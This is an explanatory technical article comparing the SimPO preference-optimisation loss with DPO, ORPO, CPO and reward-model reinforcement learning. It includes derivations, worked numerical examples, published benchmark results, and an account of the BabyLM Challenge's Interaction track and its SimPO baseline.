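# SimPO and similar preference objectives as interaction baselines for language models, compared with reward-model reinforcement learning

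## Two ways to train on feedback, and what an interaction baseline is

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) is a loss function for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published it in 2024. It is one of several alternatives to an older approach, reinforcement learning with a reward model, in which researchers train a separate network to score responses and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In 2025 the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition in training language models on roughly as much text as a human learns language from, adopted SimPO as their baseline for models that learn by interacting with a stronger model. Both approaches can start from the same response pairs, and many of their differences in computation, data use and failure come from how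 each uses them.

### Tokens, probabilities and preferences

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary training, known as next-word or next-token prediction, raises the probability of the token that actually follows in the training text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That number shrinks quickly towards zero, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

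$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable weights $\theta$. If a model gives the three tokens of a short response the probabilities 0.1, 0.02 and 0.3, the response has probability 0.0006 and log-probability of about −7.4. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable response.

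Next-token prediction treats every text as something to imitate, and its loss has no term for a bad response. A preference pair contains both a better response and a worse one, so a model can learn from the contrast. Suppose the prompt is the opening of a story, "After breakfast the girl", and the model in training, called the student model, continues with "go to the school yesterday". A teacher model rewrites this as "went to school with her brother". The teacher is a stronger and usually frozen language model that corrects, answers or scores during the student's training. Its rewrite becomes the chosen response, and the student's version becomes the rejected one. Human annotators can also produce preference pairs by reading two responses and marking the better one.

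To train on pairs one needs a rule that connects them to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. It gives each response a score $r(x, y)$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first response, $y_w$ (the winner), to the second, $y_l$ (the loser):

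$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. The model also uses a single score per response to explain all the comparisons, so it cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

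### Two routes from the same comparisons

The first route fits the scores explicitly. Researchers take a network $r_\phi$, the reward model, and adjust its weights $\phi$ to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the collected pairs. They then freeze the reward model and train the student to maximise expected reward minus a penalty:

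$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the student with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the student from before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the student's log-probability minus the reference model's, averaged over responses that the student generates. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the student moves away. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training pairs. Without the penalty, the student can drift towards odd text that happens to get a high score.

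The expectation in the first term runs over responses that the student samples. Picking a discrete token has no derivative, so we cannot pass the reward back through the sampled text as we would with an ordinary loss. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, most commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and raises or lowers their probability according to the score, with a limit on the size of each update.

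The second route skips the reward model, and the objective above explains why this is possible. For any fixed reward, the student that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best student is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards responses with high reward, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

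$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. It cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. The preference probability can then be computed from log-probabilities under the student and the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, puts this probability into a loss and minimises it by ordinary gradient descent, much as one trains a classifier. SimPO also drops the reference model. It scores a response by the student's average log-probability per token and trains the student to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a set margin.

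The algebra that makes the two routes look interchangeable assumes a student trained to the optimum on a reward that fits the preferences. In practice, a reward model can score responses that appear in no preference pair, including new ones the student generates during training, while a preference loss provides direct evidence only about the responses in its pairs. But a preference loss needs no second training stage, no sampling inside the optimisation loop and, with SimPO, no other network in memory during the update.

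The source of the responses therefore matters a lot. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the student ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts). PPO uses such data. The student generates a batch of utterances, the reward model scores them, PPO updates the student's weights, and the updated student generates the next batch. Off-policy data come from another source, such as a downloaded file of paired answers that other models wrote and annotators ranked a year earlier. The story example above mixes the two, since the student wrote the rejected response and the teacher wrote the chosen one. If training continues for long without new samples, even the student's responses no longer represent its current version.

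Preference optimisation is often used with off-policy data and reinforcement learning with on-policy data, but the training method and the data source are separate choices. A researcher can collect fresh pairs from the student every few hundred steps and train on them with SimPO. A study that compares PPO on fresh samples with SimPO on an old dataset therefore changes both the method and the data.

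### The Interaction track of 2025

The term "interaction baseline" comes from BabyLM. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the call for papers for the third edition, opened a track named Interaction, in which a second model could take part in the student's training. The organisers train and publish baseline models for participants to beat in every track, so the new track needed its own. The full label appears in the title of a model card by Gül, one of the organisers, *Model Card for the Preference Optimization Interaction Baseline*. That card describes a plain GPT-2 model trained on next-token prediction, so he probably reused the heading from the SimPO model's card. More broadly, an interaction baseline is any simple published method of learning from feedback on the student's own output, against which researchers measure new interactive methods.

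The track's rules limited what could pass between the two models, but not the teacher's training data. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the student could receive at most 100 million words of outside text, including any text the teacher generated for it, and could generate at most 100 million words of its own. The teacher had to be one of three Meta Llama Instruct models (with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters) or any language model below 1 billion parameters. Participants could fine-tune it as they pleased.

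They could not, however, show the student the teacher's weights, its hidden states (the activations inside the network) or its output distribution (the probabilities of all possible next tokens). The last restriction matters most in practice, because a student trained to match the output distribution receives far more information per word than it would from the text alone. This technique is called knowledge distillation. Without it, the teacher had to help mainly through text and scores, by correcting the student, answering it, writing training examples or giving marks.

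All tracks except the smallest also limited total word exposure, which counts every word a student processes in training, including repeats. The limit was 1 billion words, or about ten passes over a 100-million-word corpus. In the Interaction track, words the student generated also counted towards it. The organisers had noticed in 2024 that more passes over the data gave better models, which favoured teams with more computing power. They also thought it implausible that a child hears the same sentence dozens or hundreds of times.

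Under these rules, when the 100-million-word budget is full, every sentence of correction from the teacher replaces a sentence of ordinary text, and every completion the student writes uses exposure that could have gone to another pass over the corpus. An interactive method must therefore improve the student more per word than plain reading does to show any gain.

For most tracks, the organisers used the previous year's winning entries as baselines where they could. The Interaction track had no previous winners. The call described its baselines as "examples of how feedback and interaction can be instantiated" in training, and the organisers hoped participants would improve on them. A later system that beats one of these baselines has therefore improved on a worked example that nobody had shown to be the strongest available method.

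The call described two planned baselines, one for each route above. The first would use PPO to fine-tune a model pretrained on the BabyLM corpus. The rewards would come from a small network trained on conversations between children and caregivers to predict how a caregiver would react to an utterance. In the second, a Llama teacher would rewrite the student's completions over 20 rounds. The student would train on the rewritten text and then use SimPO to train on pairs of rewritten and original completions.

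Only the second baseline, SimPO, appears in the findings report's results table, and the report describes no other baseline for the track. Charpentier and colleagues don't explain there why the PPO model is missing. Its absence is a pity, but less of a loss than it first appears, because the two planned baselines differed in algorithm, in the kind of feedback (a caregiver's likely reaction or a teacher's rewriting), and in the stage of training at which the feedback arrived. From the two scores, participants could have learned which recipe worked better on the BabyLM tests, but little about whether SimPO or PPO makes better use of the same feedback.

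### The rules and baselines in 2026

The Interaction track lasted one year. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the call for the fourth edition, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) merged Interaction and Multimodal, the image-and-text track, into the two standard text tracks, Strict (100 million words of training text) and Strict-Small (10 million). They explained that there had been too few submissions to justify separate tracks and that no Interaction submission had outperformed the models in Strict.

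The 2025 figures only partly support these reasons. Multimodal drew one model, but Interaction drew ten models from four participants, while Strict drew seven from four. The Interaction winner scored 54.4 on the language tasks, clearly below the best Strict submission's 58.4. The gap was smaller on the macro average, which also counts how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. There the Interaction winner scored 37.6, and the only Strict submission above it in the results table was a workshop paper with 39.0.

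The BabyLM (2026) guidelines still allow teacher feedback in both text tracks, as long as an entry stays within its track's limits, which now include a cap on numerical rewards.

| Limit | Interaction, 2025 | Strict, 2026 | Strict-Small, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text, including the teacher's | 100M words | 100M words | 10M words |
| Text generated by the student | 100M words | 100M words (as input to the teacher) | 10M words (as input to the teacher) |
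| Scalar rewards from the teacher | no separate limit | 100M | 10M |
| Total word exposure | 1B words | 1B words | 100M words |

The new cap on rewards will rarely limit methods that give one score per response. A student model that writes ten-word responses reaches the limit of 100 million generated words after 10 million responses, having used a tenth of its allowed rewards. The cap would start to matter for a method that scores every token or scores the same response many times.

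Choshen and colleagues kept the fixed list of permitted teachers and also barred the student from seeing the teacher's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Distillation is now allowed only if the words the teacher trained on count towards the student's own limit. This effectively bans Llama models as teachers, but a team could still distil from a teacher it had trained itself on a few million words.

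The organisers announced that the SimPO model would carry over from the Interaction track to both Strict and Strict-Small as a baseline, alongside GPT-2 Small and GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. They announced no PPO baseline. SimPO was a baseline only for interactive methods in 2025, but in 2026 it is compared with models that learn from text alone.

The organisers have also introduced a detoxified training corpus. Work in the 2025 Interaction track had found that models trained on the Strict corpus could produce toxic text and hate speech, which got in the way of longer exchanges with a teacher. A SimPO baseline retrained on the new corpus would not be strictly comparable with the 2025 baseline.

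The new structure was still in place in September, when *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on a Strict-Small entry, listed the tracks as Strict-Small, Strict and Multilingual. The Multilingual track is new and covers English, Dutch and Chinese. BabyLM has published the 2026 GPT-2 baseline for Strict on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but it is unconfirmed whether a 2026 SimPO model has been released. The workshop meets in Budapest between 24 and 29 October 2026.

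## How the SimPO objective works

SimPO is DPO with a different reward and an added margin, so its loss is easiest to understand by starting from DPO's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives DPO from the fact that the best student under the KL-penalised objective is a tilted reference model. The proof is short and shows what the reference model contributes to the loss.

### From the penalised objective to DPO's loss

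Take one prompt $x$ and let $\pi$ be any candidate student. Because $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm of the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

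The denominator on the right is the tilted reference model before normalisation, which equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$. Taking $Z(x)$ out of the logarithm turns the whole expression into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The other term does not depend on $\pi$, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

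DPO uses this result backwards. Any student $\pi_\theta$, even a half-trained one, is the best possible student for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. This log-ratio is the student's implicit reward. With it in place of the reward model's score, the constant cancels and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

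A response has a positive implicit reward when the student assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does, even if both probabilities are low. DPO therefore trains on how much each response's probability has changed since the start of training. The KL penalty is no longer a separate term but is implicit in the use of the reference model (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). The coefficient $\beta$ still sets the penalty's strength, because with a small $\beta$ the student must move a long way from the reference model before the two implicit rewards differ by much.

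### SimPO's two changes

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had two complaints about the log-ratio. Computing it means running every pair through a second model. And the student generates text without the reference model, so DPO optimises a quantity that plays no part in generation. They replaced it with $\beta$ times the student's average log-probability, written $a_\theta$ here:

$$a_\theta(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|},\qquad r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y)=\beta\,a_\theta(y)$$

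They also subtracted a target margin $\gamma>0$ from the difference between the two rewards. Inserting both changes into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the SimPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)\big)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Statisticians call a constant like SimPO's target reward margin a home advantage when it appears in a Bradley-Terry model. In SimPO, the advantage goes to the rejected response, so the chosen response counts as the likely winner only if its reward is higher by more than the margin.

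The argument about generation applies directly to some decoding methods, such as beam search, that rank candidates by average log-probability. It applies less directly to ordinary sampling, which draws one token at a time and never computes an average. SimPO still has a more modest advantage for sampling because it trains the student's own probabilities directly, whereas DPO can rank a pair correctly while the student still finds the worse response more probable. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by its implicit reward, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability.

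The difference could matter for BabyLM students. BLiMP, a grammar test in the BabyLM evaluation, checks whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in a minimal pair the higher probability, without using a reference model. A student that had learned DPO's ranking perfectly could still fail this comparison on the pairs it trained on.

SimPO arrived without a derivation from a reinforcement-learning objective to match DPO's. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supplied a partial one. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the student spreads its probability over different responses:

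$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The same steps as before give a best student proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, with no reference model. The reward is therefore $\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)$ plus a constant that cancels. This explains why SimPO has no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün say that the division by length and the margin are empirical additions to the derivation, so experiments have to justify both. Experiments also have to show that the student stays close enough to its starting point, because no term in the loss keeps it there.

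### The gradient, term by term

The gradient of the loss shows what a single update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

$$s_\theta=\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\gamma\right)$$

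Training moves the weights against the gradient, and the gradient has a minus sign in front, so the weights move in the direction given by the bracket. The $y_w$ term raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and the $y_l$ term lowers that of the rejected one.

The factor $s_\theta$ weights each pair between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the student gives the rejected response a much higher probability per token than the chosen one, and close to 0 when the chosen response leads by far more than the margin. If the two responses are equally probable per token, the weight is $\sigma(\gamma)$, which is 0.73 with a margin of 1 and 0.5 without a margin.

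The factors $1/|y_w|$ and $1/|y_l|$ divide each response's gradient by its length, so a response doesn't contribute more to the update just because it is longer. DPO's gradient has the same form without these factors, and its weight depends on log-ratios to the reference model. DPO counts every token equally, so a 200-token response contributes 20 times as many terms to the gradient as a 10-token response. Meng and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that DPO can exploit length.

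The $\beta$ outside the bracket scales the whole update, and the $\beta$ inside $s_\theta$ controls how sharply the weight changes with the gap between the averages.

### One pair under both losses

Suppose the chosen response has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 5, with these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 10 | 5 |
| Log-probability under the student | −20 | −9 |
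| Average per token | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −22 | −9.5 |
| Student minus reference model | +2.0 | +0.5 |

With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the argument of SimPO's logistic function is $2(-2.0+1.8)-1=-1.4$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-1.4)=1.62$, compared with 0.69 for an argument of zero. The student assigns the chosen response a lower per-token probability than the rejected one, so SimPO treats the pair as a clear mistake and gives it a weight $s_\theta$ of 0.80.

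DPO with $\beta=0.1$ has an argument of $0.1(2.0-0.5)=0.15$ and a loss of 0.62. The student already ranks the pair correctly under DPO's measure, because the chosen response has gained more since the start of training (2.0) than the rejected one (0.5). DPO will still try to widen this gap, with a weight of 0.46, but no term in its loss specifically rewards reversing the order of the averages.

The two updates also weight tokens differently. SimPO pushes each chosen token up with a weight of $2\times0.80/10=0.16$ and each rejected token down with a weight of 0.32, totalling 1.6 for either response. In DPO every token has a weight of about 0.046, so the chosen response, which is twice as long, receives twice the total. Only the proportions matter here, because optimisers such as Adam rescale the overall size of an update.

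If SimPO used the summed log-probability instead of the average, and the rejected response stayed at −9, the student would have to raise the chosen response from −20 to above −9 to rank it higher. That requires an average above −0.9, or a typical token probability above 0.41, while the rejected response's tokens are at about 0.17. A loss on sums requires this sort of inflation whenever the better response is the longer one.

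DPO also uses sums, but it subtracts the reference model's sums, which depend on length in much the same way. In our pair, the reference sums give a margin of $0.1(-22+9.5)=-1.25$, which more than offsets the penalty on the longer response. We can therefore read DPO as a loss with a separate margin for each pair, computed from the reference model, whereas SimPO uses the same margin for every pair.

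### What the margin asks for

The argument of the sigmoid in SimPO's loss reaches zero when the chosen response's average log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$. With the settings above, this ratio is 0.5, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ in probability. The target margin is therefore met when the geometric mean probability of the chosen response's tokens is about 1.65 times that of the rejected response's tokens. In the example, the geometric means are 0.14 for the chosen response and 0.17 for the rejected one. If the rejected response's mean stayed the same, the chosen response's would have to rise to 0.27.

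Training still pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses wider after it reaches the target. The weight $s_\theta$ is 0.5 at the target and 0.27 at twice the target. Because the loss depends only on the size of the gap, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster.

Later researchers often treat 0.5 as the standard $\gamma/\beta$ ratio. The SimPO runs in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) use $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ at every dataset size from 100 to 10,000 pairs, on the grounds that this ratio had performed best across benchmarks. However, the ratios that Meng and colleagues originally found by tuning range from 0.12 to 0.8, which correspond to probability factors of 1.13 and 2.2. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) uses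 ratios from 0.3 to 0.8 across four starting models. A ratio of 0.5 is therefore a sensible starting point for tuning, but probably not the best final value.

### ORPO and CPO

SimPO was not the only loss of its time to drop the reference model. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) puts an imitation term in its place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

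Here $p_\theta$ is the exponential of the average log-probability, which gives a typical token probability, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part is ordinary next-token training on the chosen response, which ties the student to good text from the dataset instead of to an earlier copy of itself. The second part compares the odds of the two responses, and for improbable text the odds are almost the same as the probability. In the worked pair, the log-odds are −1.85 and −1.62, compared with average log-probabilities of −2.0 and −1.8. With $\lambda=1$, the first part contributes 2.0 to the loss and the second contributes 0.82. The loss has no margin and no $\beta$. ORPO is designed to combine instruction tuning and preference training in one stage, starting from a plain pretrained model.

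Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which researchers developed for machine translation, also adds an imitation term but compares summed log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

CPO's comparison term is the DPO loss with a reference model that gives every response the same probability, so the two reference terms cancel. Without them, nothing offsets the effect of response length. With $\beta=0.1$, the worked pair gives $0.1(-20+9)=-1.1$ and a comparison loss of 1.39, more than double DPO's 0.62, only because the chosen response has more tokens. Only the imitation term is left to keep the student from drifting. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, CPO-trained models wrote responses about 50% longer on average than SimPO-trained ones.

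### The 2024 experiments

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setting. In the Base settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained models on UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 conversations, and then trained them on the response pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the Instruct settings, they started with the instruction-tuned models that Mistral and Meta had released. They compared SimPO with eight other losses for fixed preference data, including DPO, ORPO and CPO, and tuned each of them. They left PPO for future work, so none of their results compares SimPO with reward-model reinforcement learning.

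Two benchmarks distinguished well between the methods. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answer is better than one GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, and does not correct for length.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2 before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard before | DPO | SimPO |
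|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates in percent, and the Arena-Hard figures are plain win rates. SimPO beat DPO in every setting, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. The 1.2-point lead is well within the 95% confidence intervals. CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard in the Mistral-Instruct setting (22.6 against 21.0), perhaps because Arena-Hard did not penalise CPO's much longer answers.

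Meng and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time to find which produced the gains. Without the division by length, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 in Mistral-Base and from 32.1 to 19.1 in Mistral-Instruct, both below DPO, and the models produced long, repetitive text. Without the margin, the scores fell to 16.8 and 30.9, still above DPO. The larger drop in Mistral-Base is consistent with its larger tuned margin, as $\gamma$ was 1.6 there and 0.3 in Mistral-Instruct.

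In the SimPO experiments, raising the target margin $\gamma$ led the model to rank more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. A model that ranks given responses more accurately therefore does not necessarily write better ones.

The SimPO paper also tested DPO with SimPO's two additions, dividing by length and a margin. Dividing by length raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0 in Mistral-Base, almost to SimPO's level, with the reference model still in place. In Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered its score by 5 points. The paper attributes this difference to the data, because the Mistral-Base pairs had a strong length bias, while chosen and rejected responses in Mistral-Instruct were about equally long. Adding a margin to DPO helped in neither setting. In Mistral-Base, most of SimPO's advantage seems to have come from dividing by length, while dropping the reference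 model mainly reduced the compute needed for training.

In the Llama-3-Base setting, on eight H100 processors, SimPO cut running time by roughly 20% and peak memory per processor by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. But Meng and colleagues note that a DPO implementation needs no more memory than SimPO if it runs the reference model separately from the training updates.

Chat scores improved, but scores on other tasks fell. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3-Instruct dropped from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO and to 49.8% after DPO. Llama-3-Base dropped from 46.3% to 31.5% after SimPO and to 38.7% after DPO. Much of the loss depended on the learning rate. In a later version of the Llama-3-Instruct runs, a rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ preserved nearly all of the mathematical ability but gave only 38.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while $10^{-6}$ gave 53.7 but lowered the score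 on a similar mathematics test by 21 points.

Adding an imitation term like those in ORPO and CPO raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% in the later version but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4, compared with 67.8 for DPO, without hurting the model's mathematical performance. In September 2024, the SimPO-trained Gemma ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' votes.

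### A reward model behind the pairs

SimPO's loss contains no reward model, but the Instruct experiments used one to choose the preference pairs. For each UltraFeedback prompt, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses from the starting model, scored them with a reward model called PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They did this once, before training, so the pairs matched the model's style at the start but were not updated as the model changed.

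A preference loss can therefore depend on a reward model for its data. The reward model is used to prepare the dataset rather than in the training loop, and its errors and preferences still affect the trained model through the labels. Some of the computation also moves to this earlier stage. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training prompts, so using five responses for each means generating and scoring some 300,000 responses before the first update. The 20% saving in running time doesn't account for this preparation, though DPO in the same settings needs it too.

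The choice of reward model mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. In July 2024 Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the responses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.7 to 53.7 for SimPO and from 40.3 to 48.2 for DPO. Both gains are larger than the gap between SimPO and DPO, which was 4.4 points with the old labels and 5.5 with the new ones. They also changed SimPO's settings, raising $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10, so better labels may not explain all of its gain. The two methods tied at 47.5 on the raw win rate, which is not corrected for length.

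The BabyLM baseline avoids this dependence because it always treats the teacher's rewrite as the chosen response. It depends instead on the rewrites being better than the originals.

### Later tests against DPO

Independent researchers have found a smaller gap between SimPO and DPO. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting models with SimPO, DPO and six other losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ for each. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarized 500 Reddit test posts, its summaries won 91.6% of comparisons after SimPO training and 91.2% after DPO training, a difference of two posts.

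The methods differed more on UltraFeedback. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.5 on Arena-Hard after SimPO and 19.0 after DPO, each with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. SimPO also had the best Arena-Hard score with Mistral 7B, although IPO, a close relative of DPO, scored highest on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, all methods do about as well as DPO or worse. SimPO seems to do about as well, with a slight advantage on Arena-Hard.

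Tuning could explain part of the difference from the 2024 results. Meng and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, the smallest being 0.01, and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that DPO worked best with a smaller $\beta$, 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B, so the 2024 scores may understate what DPO could do. The later comparison was also somewhat uneven, because with Llama 3.1 8B it tested SimPO at only one learning rate and a fixed $\gamma/\beta$ of 0.5. With Mistral 7B, where the researchers also varied the margin, 0.5 worked best.

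DPO and SimPO perform similarly in mathematics. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) compared both with a new method that applies SimPO's loss to single reasoning steps. Before this training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 81.7% on GSM8K and 54.2% on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. It scored 81.9% and 54.6% after DPO, and 82.1% and 54.9% after SimPO. SimPO's lead of 0.3 points on MATH is 15 problems, which is well within chance, and neither method improved the model's scores much.

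According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, whether a loss compares the two responses or treats them separately matters more than the exact formula for the reward. SimPO, DPO, IPO and the comparison term in ORPO depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four losses, which the researchers call pointwise, push the chosen score up and the rejected score down independently. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the comparing losses beat the pointwise ones on every metric. The researchers suspect that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down together. With the 3-billion-parameter model, neither group was clearly better.

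In the same study, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied how much of UltraChat the 8-billion-parameter model saw before preference training. With 10% or more, all the losses came close to their scores with the full dataset. With only 1 to 5%, or about 2,000 to 10,000 conversations, the best losses were DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, unlike SimPO. A BabyLM student starts preference training with no instruction tuning, which might put SimPO at a disadvantage. But the student is also far smaller than any Llama in these tests and trains on corrected story continuations, so the result isn't enough to predict which loss would do better. It is a reason to run DPO alongside SimPO on such a student.

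## Running SimPO with a teacher model, step by step

The BabyLM baseline applies SimPO to a student with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The student starts with random weights because using OpenAI's trained weights would have broken the track's word limit. Charpentier and colleagues put the student through 20 rounds of writing, correction and training. The published recipe has no separate pretraining stage, so the student learns all its English in these rounds.

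### Cutting the corpus into rounds

The 100-million-word Strict corpus has six parts: speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, Simple English Wikipedia and two collections of adult conversation. The organisers cut each part into 20 equal chunks. Each round uses one randomly chosen, unused chunk from each part. This gives about 5 million words in the same proportions as the whole corpus, including roughly 1.45 million words of speech to children and 1.3 million of stories.

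They then split the chunks into data points of 512 tokens. The organisers' training figures for GPT-BERT imply about 1.6 tokens per word, and Jonas Mayer Martins's model card for a GPT-2 student of the same size implies about 1.9. A data point is therefore 270 to 320 words long, and a round contains about 16,000 to 19,000 data points.

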